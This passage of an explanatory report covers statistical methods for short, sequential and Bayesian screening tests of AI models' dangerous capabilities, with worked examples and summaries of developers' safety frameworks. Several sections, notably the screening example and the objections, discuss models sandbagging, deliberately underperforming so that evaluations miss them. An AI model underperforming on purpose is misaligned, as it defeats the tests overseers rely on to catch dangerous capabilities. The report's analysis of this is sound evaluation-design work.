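A simpler version is to clear a model only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its score is below the threshold. *AdaStop* (2026), a method for finding faults in neural networks, includes a rule of this kind for cautious users, but its default rule uses only the estimate. On a test of 40 randomly chosen items with a 50% threshold, the default rule would clear any model with 19 or fewer right answers. The cautious rule, with a 95% interval, would require 13 or fewer. A model whose true score is exactly 50% would pass the default rule 44% of the time and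 the cautious one 2% of the time. The cautious rule would also lead to more full evaluations, since about four in five models with a true score of 40% would fail it.

Such an interval accounts only for chance in the choice of test items, not for refusals, sandbagging or progress before the next test. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Choosing the margin is hard. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy mentioned a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of policy changes that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish that buffer. In October 2024, the company said its techniques couldn't predict such buffers with confidence.

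### Stopping once the answer is clear

A sequential test checks the results as they come in and stops when they support a decision. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. For the 50% threshold, it could work as follows:

1. Choose one pass rate clearly above the threshold, such as 60%, and one clearly below it, such as 40%. The range between them is the indifference region, where the evaluator accepts either decision.
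2. After each answer, divide the likelihood of all the answers so far at 40% by their likelihood at 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies this ratio by 1.5, and each right answer divides it by 1.5.
3. Clear the model if the ratio reaches an upper limit, run the full suite if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise ask another item.

If the evaluator will tolerate a 5% chance of clearing a 60% model and a 10% chance of running the full suite on a 40% model, the limits are 0.90/0.05 = 18 and 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105, the same values that *ConSol* (2025) gives for these error rates. The evaluator clears the model once it has 8 more wrong answers than right ones, and runs the full suite once it has 6 more right than wrong. The table shows what happens if the items are a random sample and the answers are independent.

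| True pass rate | Average number of items | Chance of clearing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 34 | 92% |
| 50% | 48 | 43% |
| 60% | 28 | 4% |
| 80% | 10 | under 0.1% |

A fixed test with the same error rates at 40% and 60% would need about 60 items. The saving is largest for models far from the threshold. A model exactly at 50% has a 43% chance of being cleared, so a cautious evaluator should move the indifference region down until its upper edge is at the threshold.

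Exam boards use sequential tests for pass-or-fail decisions, usually with a maximum length. Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011), in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated such exams with 1,136 real items and a maximum of 50 per person. With limits set for a 5% error rate, the standard method failed 16% of people at the upper edge of the indifference region, who should have passed. Most tests reached the maximum, and the forced decision was often wrong. In a dangerous-capability test, the same mistake would clear a model that is above the threshold. Bartroff and colleagues restored the 5% rate by calculating the limits from simulations. A second test they designed, which compares the cut-off with the current best estimate of ability, was about half as long for people who deserved to pass.

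Bartroff and colleagues note that earlier researchers recommended picking the items that are most informative at the cut-off, rather than at the model's estimated ability, when the only aim is to classify the model. If a weak model clearly fails those items, it can be classified as below the cut-off without measuring its exact ability.

#### Why repeated checks need wider intervals

Recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch makes a false result more likely, because each check is another chance for the interval to fall entirely above or below the threshold by luck. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false result from 5% to about 14%. One correction, Pocock's method, widens the interval at every check, from 1.96 standard errors on each side to about 2.41 for five checks.

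In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to results from 206 vision-language models. They stopped testing a model once it was clearly below 60 points, and tested the others until their scores were known to within 2 points. This took 30% of the full set of samples, compared with 50% without the cut-off. The size of the saving is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the same precision takes only about 30% of the samples with no cut-off.

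Close cases still require many test items. When Arviv and colleagues compared pairs of models, pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole dataset. *Are We Testing Too Much?* likewise warns that close comparisons may require almost the full benchmark. A developer who expects most new models to score near a threshold should therefore not count on a short test to save much testing.

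### Bayesian stopping

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, August 2026) presents a Bayesian method from the UK AI Security Institute. After each batch of answers, the method updates a probability distribution for the AI model's score, and it stops testing when the range containing 97% of the probability is less than 5 points wide. It can also stop early if that range has almost stopped narrowing. It uses a hierarchical statistical model, which combines information from different items and allows for repeated attempts at the same item. It doesn't need earlier AI models for calibration.

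Pilditch tried the method in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. It used 57% to 97% fewer attempts than the full runs. The scores differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Part of the reduction comes from cutting repeated attempts, so it would be smaller for an evaluator who normally runs each item once.

The method stops when the score is precise, even if it is still unclear whether the model is above the threshold. Suppose a model gets 3 of its first 20 items right and the threshold is 50%. With a uniform prior, the chance that its true pass rate is above 50% is already below 0.1%, but narrowing the range to 5 points would take nearly 1,000 independent attempts at that pass rate. For a model with an estimated score of 49%, the program could stop with a range of 46.5% to 51.5%, which still includes the threshold. An evaluator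 could instead stop when the probability of being above the threshold falls below 1% or rises above 99%. Pilditch discusses rules of this kind but built the program to measure performance.

Bayesian results stay valid no matter how often the evaluator checks them, but only if the statistical model is right. In one of Pilditch's simulations, ranges meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A developer who read the upper end of such a range as a firm limit would clear too many models.

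A model that completes an attack in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a simple stopping rule might then end testing with an estimate near zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Pilditch's program multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the limit, so testing continues longer. None of the nine main settings had a success rate that low, so that experiment didn't test the safeguard, but separate simulations did.

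### A screening example

Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints, of which 5 are above the threshold, and a short test that costs 2% as much as the full suite. The test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous checkpoints that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of the others that it clears, is 80%. The developer runs the full suite on every flagged checkpoint:

- Flagged: 5 × 0.9 + 95 × 0.2 = 4.5 + 19 = 23.5
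- Missed: 5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- Cost: 100 × 0.02 + 23.5 = 25.5 full evaluations

This takes about a quarter of the resources needed to test everything. The chance of missing at least one of the five dangerous checkpoints is 41% if the errors are independent.

The developer can miss fewer dangerous models by lowering the score at which the test flags a model. If the scores of dangerous models and other models are normally distributed with equal spread, raising the sensitivity to 99% lowers the specificity to about 42%. The table compares this lower threshold with the original test and with a case where sandbagging cuts the sensitivity to 40%.

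| Case | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Missed | Cost in full evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90% | 80% | 23.5 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| Lower cut-off | 99% | 42% | 60 | 0.05 | 62 |
| Sandbagging | 40% | 80% | 21 | 3 | 23 |

Sandbagging slightly lowers the cost of screening, so a developer who tracks only cost would not notice a problem. But it raises the share of cleared checkpoints that are above the threshold from 0.7% in the original case to 3.8%, not much below the 5% among all checkpoints before testing.

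Running the full suite on a random tenth of the cleared checkpoints would add about 8 evaluations. If the short test had wrongly cleared three checkpoints, this sample would catch at least one of them only 27% of the time, so a developer would need several rounds to notice that the test had become less sensitive. The calculation also assumes that the full suite gives the right answer. A model that sandbags on the short test may also sandbag on the full suite, and current methods for detecting this are unreliable.

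### Screening in current safety frameworks

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a two-stage process. The company first runs benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It runs them during and after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment, and at least every six months for models covered by the framework. Any model with frontier-level results then gets a deeper assessment of dangerous capabilities, which includes trying to bring out the model's best performance.

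Microsoft currently considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator, but plans to move towards testing dangerous capabilities more directly. The current screen could miss models with specialised hazardous training. Outsiders can't calculate how many, because the framework's description of the screen doesn't specify what score counts as frontier-level.

The Frontier Model Forum describes other triggers for fuller testing. Some developers set a minimum amount of training compute, below which models skip the assessments unless they have specialised abilities, such as those from training on biological sequences. Many also decide in advance how large a performance increase or how long an interval will trigger fuller testing. Developers may test more models than seem necessary, because missing a dangerous capability has worse consequences than running an extra test. An unexpectedly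 low score can also trigger more testing, since it may come from a faulty setup or deliberate underperformance.

Like OpenAI's policy, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had two stages, a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and the assessments were more subjective than it wanted. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing a new model with an earlier one is easier than judging whether it has reached the threshold. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary, the current policy similarly requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the risks have changed when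 a model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report.

### How testing effort affects the delay

The best argument for short tests is that developers can run them often. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how testing effort affects the time it takes to notice a crossed threshold. They place danger on a single scale and assume that AI advances by one unit per time step. The detection rate r(u) measures how good the available tests are at finding danger at level u. If the threshold is y* and AI has reached level y, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing is

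exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y* to y

With a constant detection rate r, the chance of not having noticed the crossing by level y is e^(−r(y − y*)), where y* is the threshold. In the main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the expected delay from 1.5 steps to 0.5, which matches rates of 0.5 and 2. At the lower rate, the chance of never noticing the crossing is just under 10%.

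That chance rises to about 40% if the rate drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, because e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 0.41. With the higher initial rate, it is only about 9%. If the threshold is beyond the point where testing becomes sparser, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% in both cases. A short test therefore needs items both near the threshold and well above it. These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise false alarms.

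Frequent short tests can detect a dangerous capability sooner than infrequent full evaluations, even if they sometimes miss it. Suppose a developer runs a full evaluation every six months, and it always detects when a model has crossed a capability threshold. If the crossing happens at a random time, the average delay before detection is three months. A monthly short test with 90% sensitivity, followed by a full evaluation whenever it flags the model, would reduce the delay to about 0.6 months. With 40% sensitivity, the delay would be about two months, as long as a miss one month did not make a miss the next month more likely.

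For a model below the threshold, false alarms account for most of the resources that monthly short tests use. Six short tests take only 0.12 times the resources of one full evaluation, but with 80% specificity they would trigger about 1.2 full evaluations. The total over six months is equivalent to about 1.3 full evaluations, compared with 1 for the six-monthly schedule and 6 for monthly full evaluations.

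The Frontier Model Forum notes that if more frequent testing reveals a worrying capability during training, the developer can tighten security before the model is finished. This matters most for capabilities that are dangerous even before release, for instance if someone steals the weights. But frequent tests should not be rushed. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six, partly to avoid hurried attempts to bring out a model's full ability.

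### Objections and replies

One objection is that short tests give false reassurance. Repeating a test monthly helps only if its errors vary from month to month. If a model hides its ability every time, or the test lacks the relevant items, the test will miss the ability every month. Supporters can reply that developers should use short tests only to add full evaluations to the regular schedule, never to cancel scheduled ones. In the example above, keeping the six-monthly full evaluation would raise the amount of testing from the equivalent of 1.3 full evaluations to 2.3. This gives earlier warning than the original schedule but requires more testing, so a developer can't also count it as a saving.

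Another objection is that test items leak, which usually causes false alarms but can also hide danger. If the calibration models had seen an item, it will look easier than it is. Suppose every item's estimated difficulty is 1 too low. A new model that has an ability of 0 and hasn't seen the items will then get an ability estimate of about −1. A developer who knows the items could also train a model to fail them, and 25 items are much easier to target than several thousand.

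Exam boards limit this risk by restricting how often each item appears. Bartroff and colleagues simulated a rule under which no item appears in more than a quarter of tests. For a 50-item test, this means drawing at random from at least 200 suitable items, in the right proportions for each topic. The rule made their tests longer and less accurate because the best items weren't always available. A benchmark for dangerous capabilities with only ten agent tasks is too small to follow such a rule, so its developer would have to keep the tasks secret and write new ones regularly.

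Short tests are hardest to defend for models unlike any in the calibration set. *Are We Testing Too Much?* reports that methods based on earlier models' answers can lose their advantage over random sampling when new models are much stronger. Sequential tests on random items avoid this problem because they don't need calibration, but they shorten testing less and still predict only the score on the same benchmark. A developer could also skip the short test and run the full suite on any model with a new training method, specialised hazardous training data or a new ability such as computer use. The Frontier Model Forum supports part of this approach, saying that new abilities that could help with laboratory work may warrant thorough assessment even when a model's general scores are below the frontier.
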